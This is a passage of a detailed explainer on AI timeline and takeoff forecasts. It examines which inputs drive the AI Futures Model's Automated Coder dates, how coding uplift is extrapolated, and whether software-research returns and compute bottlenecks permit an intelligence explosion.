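### Which inputs move the date most

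The team behind the model ran a basic sensitivity analysis and added sliders to the model's website for the five inputs that most influence timelines and takeoff together. The date of the AC depends most on the horizon's present doubling time, the horizon an AC needs, and q. How fast AI's research taste improves has more effect on the length of takeoff.

These three inputs affect the simulation only by setting the effective compute that an AC needs. On the website's original settings, raising q to 0.99 moves the AC's arrival to January 2040, and raising the present doubling time to 9.5 months instead moves it to December 2039. The rest of the simulation is nearly the same in both cases, and superintelligence follows a little over four years later. Even with the required horizon at the top of its slider and q raised to 0.95, the AC arrives in July 2038.

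Two people can therefore get the same forecast for different reasons. One might think that long tasks are no easier to learn than short ones, while the other might think that METR's recent trend overstates the pace of progress.

The effect of q also depends on the other inputs. When AI Futures Project set q to 1 and kept Kokotajlo's other inputs, the forecast date for the AC moved five years later, to 2034. Also setting the doubling time to 4 months brought the date back to 2030.

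A straight-line calculation roughly matches the model for the faster trend but not for the slower one. Going from half an hour to 3 years of work takes 13.6 doublings. At 4 months each, these take 54 months and end in mid-2030, as in the model. At 5.5 months each, they take 75 months and end in early 2032, two years before the model's date. The slowdown in computation and hiring probably explains most of that difference, since the slower trend needs several years of progress after 2030.

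On the website's original settings, setting q to 1 gives 2042 instead of 2034. Much of this gap probably comes from the required horizon. Going from Kokotajlo's 3 years to Lifland's 125 takes 5.4 more doublings, and with q at 1 none of them is easier than the first. The range Kwa found for this input, from 2028 to 2049, therefore depends on how the other inputs are set.

### Two forecasters with the same equations

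Kokotajlo considers 125 years far more than AI would need to automate most coding. His and Lifland's estimates of the required horizon differed by a factor of about 40, but their model medians were only about a year apart. The table above suggests this is because the two requirements differ by 0.7 orders of magnitude at q = 0.92, or about eight months of growth at the assumed pace. If both had used q = 1, the difference would have been 2.5 orders of magnitude.

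Their final forecasts were further apart than the model's results. Kokotajlo kept his median at late 2029, while Lifland moved his from late 2030 to mid-2032. More than half of the final gap of about two and a half years therefore came from Lifland's adjustment after the simulation. Someone comparing only the two published medians could mistakenly attribute the whole gap to the inputs.

Both also widened their distributions. Lifland moved his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. Kokotajlo put a 9% chance on dramatic changes by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance on still having no AGI in 2050. After the progress of the previous five years, he found it hard to believe that the AC was more than five years away. His intuition therefore favored earlier dates than the model's, but he decided it was probably wrong and mostly followed the model.

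AI Futures Project's headline claim was that the new model's forecast was three to five years later than the AI 2027 model's, but that comparison used Lifland's inputs. Kokotajlo told a reader on the project's blog that his own forecast had moved by more like two years, from 2027 to 2029, and explained that he and Lifland prefer different settings for various parameters.

### The April 2026 revision

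Three months after the launch, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the required horizon from 3 years to 1. AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's AC median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

In December, Kokotajlo had entered the 4-month doubling time only as an alternative to test. He suspected the recent speedup was temporary, because companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on tasks with checkable results) since 2024 and could not keep expanding it at the same pace. He thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. METR then released revised measurements with a faster trend, and new models such as Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 continued the pace.

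New measurements supported the shorter doubling time, though Kokotajlo still had to judge how long the recent pace would last. He based the shorter required horizon on his impression of Claude Opus 4.6. No measurement shows what horizon an AC needs, and someone else impressed by the model could just as reasonably have kept the old requirement and concluded that AI was closer to meeting it.

The series used earlier shows roughly how much each change contributed. With q at 0.92 and a start at half an hour, reaching 3 years of work takes 47 months at the old doubling time. Changing only the doubling time reduces this to 34 months, and changing only the requirement reduces it to 43. Making both changes reduces it to 32. The doubling time accounts for most of this 15-month reduction, which is close to the year and a half by which Kokotajlo's median moved.

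Lifland's revision suggests the same. His median moved about as far as Kokotajlo's, although the April update lists no change to his required horizon. The comparison is imperfect because adding new models also raised the horizon from which the trend starts. Both forecasters also considered other developments, such as the growth of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, which had reached $2.5 billion in annualized revenue nine months after its release.

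### Three ways to set the compute requirement

By August 2026 the forecasters wanted a method that depended less on q and on the required horizon. Lifland and colleagues kept the time horizon as one anchor for setting the compute requirement and added two others, company revenue and coding uplift. Each forecaster assigns a weight to every anchor, and the simulation combines the results in proportion to those weights. The same update changed some of the equations, mostly in ways that affect takeoff.

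The revenue anchor works much like the time-horizon anchor. It links the leading AI developer's annualized revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, and extends that relationship to the revenue the forecaster expects when an AC arrives. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which is now rising by 15 points a year. The forecasters expected revenue growth to slow to a median of 5- to 7-fold a year.

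The required revenue is again a judgment, but while revenue grows this fast, a tenfold error in it moves the date by only one year at tenfold annual growth, or 1.4 years at fivefold. The growth rate matters more when revenue has further to grow. In December, AI Futures Project had extrapolated frontier companies' revenue from about $20 billion a year to $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy. Revenue would reach that level at the end of 2031 if it grew 4.1-fold a year, but in late 2029 if it grew tenfold, as Anthropic's alone had.

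Revenue is an indirect measure of ability because a company can earn more without improving its models, either by using a larger share of its chips to serve customers or by raising its margins. The forecasters corrected their estimates for this only by judgment. One reader of the update trusted revenue least of the anchors, arguing that much of it in 2026 came from trial projects at large companies and from computing deals that the suppliers were financing.

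For the uplift anchor, the forecaster enters the present coding uplift and how fast it is growing, which determine the automation schedule. The model then calculates the effective compute at which AI can do all the coding, so the forecaster doesn't have to guess separately the level at which an AC arrives. The forecasters gave this anchor the most weight because they were less uncertain about what uplift an AC implies than about the equivalent time horizon or revenue. They also expected uplift to grow more nearly exponentially.

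In Kokotajlo's forecast, the uplift anchor has a weight of 49.9%, according to figures from the model's website that a reader quoted to AI Futures Project. The time-horizon and revenue anchors share the rest. The uplift anchor alone gives a median of October 2027 for the AC, with an 80% interval from November 2026 to May 2031. All three anchors gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, so changing the weights would barely move his median, though he chose the inputs to all three himself.

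### The uplift calculation

The forecasters also published a version of the uplift method with only three inputs. It assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Subtracting 1 leaves only the gain from AI, since an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference. The wait is then

wait = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at the AC. The gain must rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 = 4.25 doublings. At 5 months each, the doublings take 21 months and end in May 2028. The table changes one input at a time.

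| Input changed | Doublings | Wait in months | Date of AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Present uplift of 1.04 | 8.9 | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| Present uplift of 4 | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Uplift of 32 at the AC | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |

These alternatives are not equally plausible. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, while 32 is the full model's median. Kokotajlo lowered the target to 20 because people can use AI for coding less efficiently than they would do the work themselves, an effect the full model does not represent. The target matters least because doubling the required gain adds only one doubling time. Even a target of 100 would delay the AC by only a year.

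#### How large is the present uplift?

The evidence on present uplift varied widely, and AI Futures Project had no direct measurement of the quantity it needed. A METR study from February 2026 found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In April, Anthropic's staff reported uplifts with a geometric mean of 4. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, privately estimated 1.7 for AI research labor as a whole, and the figure for coding alone would presumably be higher.

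The method becomes less sensitive to measurement error as AI becomes more useful, provided that people can still measure AI's effect. In METR's study, where the uplift is close to 1, the gain ranges from 0.04 to 0.2. This fivefold difference changes the model's date by nearly 12 months. Near an uplift of 2, an error of the same absolute size changes the date by about one month.

#### How fast is it growing?

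The doubling time comes mainly from two surveys of Anthropic's staff. In September 2025, a group chosen from the heaviest users of Claude Code reported a median uplift of 1.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The April 2026 figure of 4 was for Claude Mythos Preview. The gain (uplift minus 1) rose from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings in seven months, or one every two months. But Mythos Preview was well above Anthropic's long-term trend. If it is dated to when the trend would have reached its level of ability, the doubling time lengthens to about 3.5 months.

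The surveys are weak evidence for a growth rate, since one figure is a median for a selected group and the other is a geometric mean. AI Futures Project accepts that staff probably overestimate their uplift but argues that this would distort the growth rate only if the bias had grown. A constant bias can in fact hide faster growth. If staff had overstated their overall speed by 10% in both surveys, the true uplift would have risen from 1.14 to 3.64, which is 4.3 doublings in its excess over 1 instead of 3.6. Kokotajlo nevertheless chose a longer doubling time of 5 months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought growth had been slower.

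Kokotajlo assumes an uplift of 2 in August 2026, with the gain doubling every 5 months. Projected backward, these inputs imply an uplift of 1.25 in October 2025, almost exactly the first survey's result. They imply 1.44 in February 2026, above METR's range, and 1.57 in April, far below the second survey's 4. His inputs are thus a compromise between sources that disagree, and a forecaster who trusted only one of them would get a substantially different date.

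Kwa's inputs imply slower growth. In METR's simpler model, AI does a share f of the tasks almost instantly, so uplift is 1 ÷ (1 − f). Combining this with the model's logistic curve gives

uplift − 1 = f ÷ (1 − f) = (C × S ÷ E)^v

Here C × S is effective compute, E is its level at 50% automation, and v is the speed of automation. If effective compute grows exponentially, so does the gain from AI. In Kwa's model, computation initially grows 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency 5-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold. With Kwa's range of 1.5 to 4.2 for 1/v, the gain doubles every 5 to 14 months.

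Kokotajlo's 5 months is at the fast end of that range. The middle, about 9 months, would move the AC in the three-input model from May 2028 to late 2029. This input alone accounts for a sizable part of the gap between Kokotajlo's date and Kwa's median of 2032, although the two also forecast different milestones. Kwa's is 99% automation, which corresponds to an uplift of 100.

#### Does a large uplift mean that AI can replace coders?

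The three-input model assumes that a company would rather lose its human coders than its AIs once uplift reaches 20. One reader objected that uplift measures how much faster people work with AI, not whether AI could work without them. Human coders might become more than 32 times as fast while the company still depended on them to decide what to build and to notice mistakes. Conversely, managers might start giving work directly to AI while the measured uplift of programmers is still modest.

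The argument for the method is that AI will take over coding gradually, so uplift indicates how much of the work is left. This is reasonable if the remaining tasks are automated at a steady rate. But if a few tasks remain hard to automate for years, uplift would level off below the target and the extrapolated date would be too early.

The full model differs in the last stage. Its automation curve has a ceiling above 100%, so the doubling time of the gain shortens as the AC approaches, and AI's help with research also makes effective compute grow faster. With Kokotajlo's inputs, the full model's uplift anchor gives a median seven months earlier than the three-input model's, even though its target is 32 instead of 20.

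### What the forecasters concluded in August

The final forecasts for the AC, which assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, were as follows.

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters nearly agree on the earliest plausible date, with 10th percentiles within five months of each other, but their 90th percentiles are up to 40 years apart. They disagree mainly about how likely it is that progress stalls or that the model is missing something important.

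Some of this again came from adjustments outside the model. With Halstead's inputs, the model gave a 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this overconfident and reduced the figures to 60% and 80%. Lifland again allowed for unknown mistakes and data shortages, though he allowed less for mistakes than he had with the AI 2027 model.

Kokotajlo moved his date one month earlier because events seemed to be unfolding at about 75% of the speed in the AI 2027 scenario. At that rate, the AC would arrive in mid-2027. This check also depends on a judgment about one input, the pace of events, which AI Futures Project estimated at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed depending on which measures it included. At 60%, which Kokotajlo also considered, the date would be early 2028.

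Commenting on the August update by Lifland and colleagues, a reader pointed out that the gap between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts had not narrowed as the predicted dates approached, and had grown relative to the time remaining. Lifland replied that this relative measure exaggerates the practical difference, since forecasts of one day and ten days would call for much the same action. He still found it somewhat concerning that the absolute gap had not narrowed. By November, Lifland and colleagues all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, after METR estimated how much AI was already accelerating Anthropic's progress.

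## Which inputs decide how fast takeoff is?

Once AI can do AI research, each improvement in software gives a company more and better automated researchers, which then improve the software further. This loop can speed up or die away, depending mainly on r, the returns to software research. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model also covers progress after AI has fully automated research, but Davidson does not claim that it models this stage well. The models that focus on this stage have central values of r on both sides of 1, the threshold between the two outcomes.

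### Why the threshold is at r = 1

Suppose that a company's chips stay the same and AI does all of its research. When software efficiency doubles, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on those chips. But the next doubling is also harder. Efficiency doubles r times for each doubling of cumulative research effort, so each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. With twice as many researchers, the time it takes is multiplied by

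b = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 2, the next doubling takes 1.41 times as much effort as the last, and twice the workforce finishes it in 71% of the time. If r is 0.8, it takes 2.38 times as much effort, and twice the workforce needs 19% more time. If r is 1, the effort required doubles along with the workforce, so each doubling takes the same time and progress is exponential.

The table shows how long a series of doublings takes if the first one takes 4 months.

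| b | r | Ten doublings | Twenty doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.06 | 13 months | 13 months |
| 1 | 1 | 40 months | 80 months |
| 1.2 | 0.79 | 104 months | 62 years |

At b = 0.7, the second ten doublings take about 11 days in total. The formula then gives infinitely many doublings in 13.3 months, so in practice something it leaves out, such as a limit on software efficiency, must stop them. At b = 1.2, progress never stops but soon becomes too slow to matter.

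Small differences in r near the threshold of 1 have little effect at first and a very large one later. Ten doublings take 31 months if r is 1.1 and 58 months if it is 0.9. Thirty doublings take 56 months if r is 1.1 and 38 years if it is 0.9. A forecaster whose range for r includes 1 is therefore uncertain about whether progress will speed up or slow down during takeoff, as well as how long takeoff will last.

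### Forethought's model

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) then simulated how much progress would follow. The simulation starts when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast, and it holds the company's computing power constant from then on.

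The model has three main inputs and a fourth that matters less.

| Input | Low | Median | High | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speedup of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 | Surveys and a simple economic model, lowered by judgment |
| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision, with five adjustments |
| Distance to the limits of software, in orders of magnitude | 6 | 11 | 16 | Comparison with human learning, then guesses |
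| Benefit of more researchers in parallel, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Judgment |

Davidson and Houlden draw the inputs independently. They use a uniform distribution for the distance to the limits and log-uniform distributions for the other three inputs. A log-uniform distribution makes every doubling within its range equally likely and gives values outside it zero probability.

The input p accounts for duplicated work and for experiments that need computation as well as researchers. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 2^p, so each doubling of software takes 2^(p × (1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. This factor equals b only if p is 1. A lower p leaves the threshold at r = 1 but makes progress speed up or slow down more gradually. At r = 2.06, for example, ten doublings take 26 months with p at 0.3, compared with 13 months in the table above.

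#### Where the ranges come from

Estimates of the initial speedup vary by method. Five AI researchers, asked directly, gave answers that imply about 10, while their estimates for separate sources of speedup imply 28. A survey about working with less computation implies 21, and a simple economic model gives 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8 because weaker AI systems would already have found many of the easy improvements.

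Their median for r is the end of a chain of adjustments:

- Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision is 1.4.
- Doubling it, because more efficient training also produces a more capable AI, gives 2.8.
- Adding improvements that come after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, gives about 4.
- Allowing for computation that no longer grows gives 3.
- Allowing for the loss of ever-larger systems on which to find new methods gives 1.7.
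- Allowing for easy improvements that will be gone by 2030 gives 1.2.

r stays above 1 only if most of the upward adjustments are right. Davidson and Houlden used a factor of 2 for the gain from greater capability, between the 1.7 suggested by small-scale experiments and the 2.5 suggested by studies of human productivity. With 1.7, r would be 1.02, and with no gain from capability it would be 0.6. Leaving out only the improvements after training would give about 0.8. Their separate estimate for efficiency alone is higher, at 1 to 2, but it omits most of the downward adjustments.

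To estimate the distance to the limits, they assumed that the first AI to automate research would take 10^28 FLOP to train. A human brain performs about 10^24 FLOP in 30 years of learning, roughly four orders of magnitude less. They then listed ways to improve on human learning, such as better teaching material and freedom from the brain's physical constraints. These added up to another 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. They cut the 14 to 10 because it seemed extreme and some of the gains might overlap.

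The limits on software affect takeoff well before software reaches them, because the model assumes that r falls linearly from its starting value to zero at the limits. In the median case, r drops below 1 a sixth of the way there, after less than two orders of magnitude of software improvement. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that this assumed decline could be too fast or too slow.

#### What drives the headline result

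The results count years of AI progress at the recent pace, including gains from both software and computation.

| Amount of progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

The initial speedup alone nearly reproduces the one-year results. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so software has to improve 6 times as fast as before to deliver three years of progress in one. If the initial speedup lasted all year, 60% of the draws would meet that threshold. Ten years of progress in one would require a 20-fold speedup, which 17% of the draws exceed. These figures are close to the published 57% and 18%, which suggests that the runs that accelerate and the runs that slow down roughly offset each other over a year.

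The four-month results depend much more on r and the limits. Without any acceleration, only 21% of draws would produce three years of progress in four months, compared with 41% in the published results, and none would produce ten years, compared with 12%. So r matters most to a planner worried about a brief burst of extreme progress, while the initial speedup matters more for estimating how much will change in a year.

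Davidson and Houlden also tested two changes to the model's structure. In one, the company has to train each new AI from scratch, so it must use some of its software gains to shorten training runs. This moved every result by two percentage points or less. In the other, AI speeds up research gradually before full automation. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose from 17% to 32%, but they had also raised the median r to 1.7 and moved the limits three orders of magnitude further away. They presume these input changes explain the rise.

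### The AI 2027 takeoff forecast

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), written for AI 2027, breaks takeoff into steps between milestones. For each step, it estimates how long human researchers would need without AI's help or additional computation, then shortens this time according to how much AI would speed up the work. One milestone is the Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR), whose lead over the best human researcher is twice that researcher's lead over the company's median researcher. The forecast also requires the Superhuman AI Researcher, another milestone, to be 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous as the human staff.

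| Step | Median time for humans alone | AI speedup at the start | Median simulated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no gap | 5 | 0.3 years |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 years | 25 | 0.3 years |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 years | 250 | 0.16 years |

Assuming a Superhuman Coder in March 2027, the median date for superintelligence was April 2028, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to after 2100. Davidson and Houlden estimate very roughly that their own model gives a 20% chance of a takeoff faster than this median.

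One guess about human researchers affects more than one step. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that it would take 10 years of human research to build an AI equal to the company's median researcher, and 5 more to match its best. Those 5 years raise the cumulative effort by half. Since they defined the gap from SAR to SIAR as twice as large, effort has to grow by half twice more:

15 × 1.5² − 15 = 18.75 years

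Guessing 10 years instead of 5 would have made the result 60 years instead of 19. The 95 years for the last step was based on a comparison with the 19, so raising the one guess by five years lengthens the human-only time for both later steps, though AI's speedup turns most of the added decades into months.

The speedups came mainly from small surveys. Six AI safety researchers estimated how fast they would work with a tenth of their computation, and their median answer was 60% of their usual speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for frontier companies, whose research uses more computation. From this they concluded that making every researcher 30 times as fast would speed up progress 7-fold. With 60%, that figure would have been roughly twice as high. They also asked eight current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone were as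 good as the company's best researcher rather than its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times.

Two methods that used such surveys gave a speedup of 24 to 26 for an SAR. Another method multiplied guesses about separate sources of speedup and gave 417, which Kokotajlo and Lifland rejected as too high. They chose 25. The same kind of multiplication had given about 6 for a Superhuman Coder, which they accepted and rounded down to 5.

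AI Futures Project later calculated that the forecast had used an r of 2.77 at one point and 1.56 at another. These correspond to b values of 0.64 and 0.78, or about 0.7 overall. Progress therefore accelerated strongly with median inputs, although at least a tenth of the runs had not reached superintelligence by 2100. FutureSearch's forecasters expected a slower takeoff, with a median of about one year from SAR to SIAR instead of 0.3 years.

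### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model replaced the guesses about human research time with a calculation of how fast AI improves at choosing and interpreting experiments, a skill called research taste. The AI Futures Project expects research taste to drive most of any software explosion. Once AI does all the coding, further improvements in coding help less and less, because the number of experiments depends on computation. A company can then progress faster mainly by learning more from each experiment.

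Three inputs determine whether taste alone could keep progress accelerating:

- how much more value the best researchers get from an experiment than the median ones;
- how quickly AI's taste improves as effective compute grows;
- how quickly software improvements get harder to find.

The ratio b is the time AI's uplift to research takes to double, divided by the time the previous doubling took. The AI Futures Project calculates b from these inputs, leaving out growth in computation, further gains in coding and the limits of intelligence. With Lifland's median inputs from December 2025, b was 1.2 (equivalent to an r of 0.79), so each doubling would take 20% longer than the last. But in 38% of the runs b was below 1, so each doubling would be faster than the last. In 17% it was below 0.7, the level in the AI 2027 forecast.

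Takeoff in the full simulation is faster than b alone suggests, because computation keeps growing and coding keeps improving. In 38% of the runs, superintelligence followed a Superhuman Coder at least as quickly as in the AI 2027 median. More computation also shortens the slowest takeoffs, so the new model gives less probability than the old one to both very fast and very slow takeoffs.

Most of the change in b since AI 2027 seems to come from how fast taste improves. The AI Futures Project estimated that speed from how quickly AI systems had moved through the human range on other measures. This comparison is indirect, because progress from average to expert level at a game or an exam may be a poor guide to progress at choosing experiments.

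By August 2026, Lifland had seen results from P-Zero Research's evaluation of research taste, and AI Futures Project reports that they led him to expect faster progress. The table shows each forecaster's updated medians. The slope sets how fast AI moves through the human range, and the multiplier compares the best researchers' taste with the median researcher's.

| Forecaster | Taste slope | Median-to-top multiplier |
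|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before the update | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| Lifland | 2.3 | 4 |
| Halstead | 2.69 | 4.35 |
| Kokotajlo | 3 | About 4 |

A rough calculation outside the model illustrates how these differences could affect r and b. If taste is lognormally distributed among researchers, AI's gain from taste is proportional to the slope times the logarithm of the multiplier. Lifland's revision raises this product by 16%, which would raise r from 0.79 to 0.91 at the December median and lower b to 1.07. Kokotajlo's values would give an r of about 1.2 and a b of 0.89. Lifland and Kokotajlo could therefore use the same equations, with slopes of 2.3 and 3, and get results on opposite sides of the threshold.

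The August update also made a structural change that slows takeoff. The model now simulates the training run a company needs to turn better software into a better AI. This reduced the chance of a very fast takeoff for both Kokotajlo and Lifland. In Davidson and Houlden's model, allowing for retraining had made almost no difference.

The forecasters again adjusted the results by judgment. In December, Lifland raised the probability of superintelligence within three years of an Automated Coder from 43% to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips. In August, Halstead capped takeoff at two, five or ten years in three quarters of the runs for the same reason. He also set a minimum of six months in a quarter of them, in case real research has delays that the equations leave out. Kokotajlo had written in December that disagreements about how to model takeoff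 mattered more at that stage than evidence about any particular input.

### Does experiment compute limit the loop?

If testing most ideas requires a large experiment, a company with millions of AI researchers and a fixed supply of computation would soon have more ideas than it could test. The opposing view is that abundant labor lets a company design experiments more carefully, run smaller ones and stop failing ones early, so it needs less computation for each discovery.

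Economists express this disagreement through the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, labor and computation are substitutes, and enough AI labor can make up for a shortage of chips. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input eventually limits progress. If σ equals 1, each input's share of the influence on progress stays constant.

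Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derived the condition for explosive growth in each case. In the table, λ is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when both labor and computation double, a is labor's share, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. The last two columns apply the conditions to Davidson and Houlden's medians, which imply λ = 0.6, a = 0.5 and β = 0.25. Both columns again assume that the first doubling takes 4 months and that software is far from its limits.

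| Substitution | Condition for an explosion | Time ratio between doublings | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ above 1 | λ > β | 0.78 | 17 months |
| σ equal to 1 | a × λ > β | 0.97 | 34 months |
| σ below 1 | None while improvements get harder to find | 1.19 | 98 months |

The table applies each case's long-run behavior from the start, so it exaggerates how soon the cases would diverge. Even so, the same estimates of λ and β can produce an explosion or a slowdown, depending on σ. Davidson and Houlden assumed that σ is exactly 1 and gave it no range, so their simulation includes this uncertainty only where the ranges for r and p happen to allow for it.

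The returns also depend on labor's share. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, keep σ at 1 but give computation two thirds of the influence, leaving labor one third. This cuts the effective returns about threefold, to below 1. Using the same shares in the table above would lower Davidson and Houlden's r from 1.2 to 0.8.

#### How low would the ceiling be?

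If σ is below 1, the loop must eventually slow down, but it could do so after an enormous acceleration. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a post by Davidson, gives an example with σ at about 0.83, in which unlimited AI labor speeds up software progress at most about 30-fold. If labor and computation start with equal weight, the ceiling is

maximum speedup = 2^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

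This gives 2 at σ = 0.5, 32 at σ = 0.83, and 512 at σ = 0.9. So someone who thinks labor and computation are complements could still accept Davidson and Houlden's whole range for the initial speedup, provided σ is not much below 0.83.

The ceiling also depends on the starting point. For a company with today's chips and a single slow researcher, the same formula would cap the research speedup from adding talent at 32-fold, which seems far too low. The equal weights make sense only if labor and computation limit progress about equally today, which nobody has shown.

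#### Measuring substitution

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the behavior of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If companies respond to such a change by using much more computation per employee, computation and researchers are good substitutes.

A direct comparison gave a σ of 2.58, well above the threshold. But useful experiments may have to get larger as the largest models do. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw computation, σ was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labor is useless without extra experiments.

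Both results rest on 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for how OpenAI split its computation between research and training, a ratio of one to three in 2024, and they applied it to every company and year. This affects the second estimate more, because a constant ratio means that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. However, the size of training runs made a large difference, when it should have made none if the first version were correct.

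Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). They also cite a different estimate for 2024, that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computation went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. They suggest that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computation to measure σ properly. An easier option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computation, or both.

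### Estimates from 2026

Two papers from the autumn of 2026 estimate how close AI development is to the threshold. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that a single r leaves out a second condition. Software can improve by making AI cheaper to run on research tasks it can already do, or by letting it do more of the tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, and if only the range of tasks grows, a fixed number of chips must be spread over more work. Both kinds of progress therefore have to be fast enough.

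Tadepalli calculates r for efficiency by dividing its growth rate, 0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale, by the growth rate of research staff, 0.86. This gives 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. For the range of tasks, Tadepalli combines METR's time horizons with the distribution of task lengths and gets a central value of 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. Both values exceed 1 in 49% of 200,000 draws. Tadepalli does not treat this as the probability of an explosion, because the input ranges only span the published evidence.

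According to Tadepalli's Sobol′ indices, learning the growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the variance in whether an explosion occurs, and learning the growth of research staff would remove 11%. Learning any one of the other four inputs would remove at most 2%. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest growth in efficiency, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

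The efficiency figure pools four estimates of annual growth. The estimate is 1.17 based on prices for running open models, 0.99 based on training computation for language models, and 0.92 based on image recognition. A study that retrained older designs found growth of only 0.09 from improvements that work equally well at every scale. Dividing each by 0.86 gives an r of 1.36, 1.15, 1.07 or 0.10. Whether r is above 1 can therefore depend on whether one counts improvements that work only on large systems.

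The low indices for the remaining inputs don't settle the dispute about experiments, because Tadepalli's model doesn't include experiment compute, so the analysis could not measure its importance. The model does include an elasticity of substitution, with an index of 2%, but it describes substitution between research tasks.

Cunningham and colleagues instead ask how much each gain in AI capability helps research. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, which makes the return to research exactly 1. On these assumptions, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each point on the index made research at least 15% more productive. They estimate from engineers' reported speedups that each point has added about 9% to research productivity since coding agents appeared, and that this figure is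 rising.

By this estimate the loop has about 60% of the strength it needs, but this result depends on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of tenfold growth a year. At that rate, with research effort growing as they assume, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below their estimate for current AI. But research effort may be growing faster than they assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation devoted to internal coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Counting this as extra effort would lower the return to research and raise the threshold.

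## Do correlations and the shape of the distributions change the forecast?

Two forecasters can agree on the median and 80% interval of every input and still get different results from the same equations. One may assume that high values of two inputs tend to occur together, while the other draws them independently. They may also spread the probability differently inside and outside the intervals. These choices mostly affect the chances of very early and very late dates, but they can also move the median, especially when a model adds up many uncertain delays.

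### When two inputs move together

In the toy model from the first section, the wait is the number of doublings AI still needs (median 11, 80% interval 7 to 15) multiplied by the doubling time (median 6 months, 80% interval 3 to 12). The program draws the two independently, but a forecaster could have reasons to link them. If AI systems generalize poorly, progress may be slow and they may also need a longer horizon before they can replace anyone, which makes the correlation positive. Unusually tidy benchmark tasks would make it negative, because horizons may grow quickly on those tasks but AI will need a longer one to be useful in real work.

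Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the variance of a sum of two correlated quantities is

Var(ln W) = s_D² + s_N² + 2ρ × s_D × s_N

Here W is the wait, s_D and s_N are the standard deviations of the logarithms of the doubling time and the number of doublings, and ρ is the correlation between those logarithms. The value of s_D is 0.541, and s_N is about 0.284 if we replace the bell curve for the number of doublings with a lognormal of the same relative spread. With that approximation, the variance of the logarithm of W is 0.373 with no correlation, 0.588 at ρ = 0.7 and 0.158 at ρ = −0.7.

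| Correlation | Median wait | 80% interval | Arrival within 3 years | Still waiting after 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
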